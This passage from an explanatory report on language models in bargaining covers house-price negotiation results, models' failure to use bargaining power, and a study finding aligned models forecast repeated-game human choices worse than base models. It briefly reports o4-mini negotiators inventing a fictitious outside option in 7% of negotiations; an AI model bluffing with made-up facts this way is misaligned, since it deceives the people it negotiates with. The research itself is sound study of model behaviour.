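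Shah and colleagues also conclude that people open near the middle of the bargaining range and model buyers open at the seller's limit, but their figures don't show where either side began. They use d as the opening offer, although d is the middle of the fitted curve. Among people, the median d was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were first offers, the typical buyer would have started above the typical seller's price and had nothing to haggle over. The figures do suggest that model buyers' offers centered on $225,000.

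The models were also poor at using bargaining power. In six further scenarios, the researchers varied one or both sides' outside options and time pressure. With details about the house, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what one would expect. Without those details, it was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six with the details and in five of the six without them, so the problem wasn't limited to the reasoning model.

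The human data didn't include these six scenarios, so they can't show that people would have adapted better. Newer models also adapt better. In Liang and Xu's supply game, the split moved in the right direction when one side could wait more easily.

Honesty differed slightly between the models, in the opposite direction from prices. The o4-mini negotiators invented an outside option 7% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 nano and 3% for people. With 100 negotiations per model, the gap between 7% and 5% could easily be due to chance.

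### Forecasting what people will accept

A model that bargains with people has to predict which offers they will refuse, and the training that makes a chatbot helpful may make this harder. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and then align it by training it to give responses that people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 openly available base models with their aligned versions.

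They gave each model the history of a game and measured the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". They then checked how well these probabilities correlated with 10,050 decisions people had made, mostly in games against language models. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, leaving out pairs that failed basic quality checks.

| Game | Base model better | Aligned model better |
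|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Dividing a sum, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Haggling over a price, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Other games played only once | 14 | 57 |

Aligned models predicted people's choices better at the start, but base models predicted them much better once the players had a history. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment teaches a model how people should behave, which is good enough for predicting a single textbook decision. After a few rounds, people retaliate, return favors and bluff, and aligned models miss more of this than base models do. Prompting the models to predict what a human would do didn't remove the gap. In the games about dividing a sum, the gap was widest among the largest models.

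Such errors can change what a model offers. The wary responder from the earlier calculation, for example, accepts an offer of 20% half the time, 40% 95% of the time, and 50% always.

| Model's forecast | Its offer | What the model earns on average | What the person earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 57% | 38% |
| People will accept 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| People will refuse anything below half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

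If a model overestimates how willing people are to accept low offers, both sides lose, and the person loses more than the model does. If it underestimates their willingness, the model loses a little and the person gains.

The study doesn't show whether alignment makes models overestimate or underestimate how often people accept offers. A correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people did accept, and it stays the same if every forecast is too high by the same amount. In one-shot games, aligned models' predictions were closer to those of game theory, which predicts that people accept almost any offer. But alignment also rewards fair and cooperative answers, which could lower the forecasts.

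The models in this study also made their forecasts without reasoning first. A reasoning model could review how a particular customer has behaved and correct a poor first guess. But information about how people behave helps only if the model applies it. DeepSeek-R1's published reasoning in the Indian-village experiment covered how people usually respond, yet its most common offer was one rupee.
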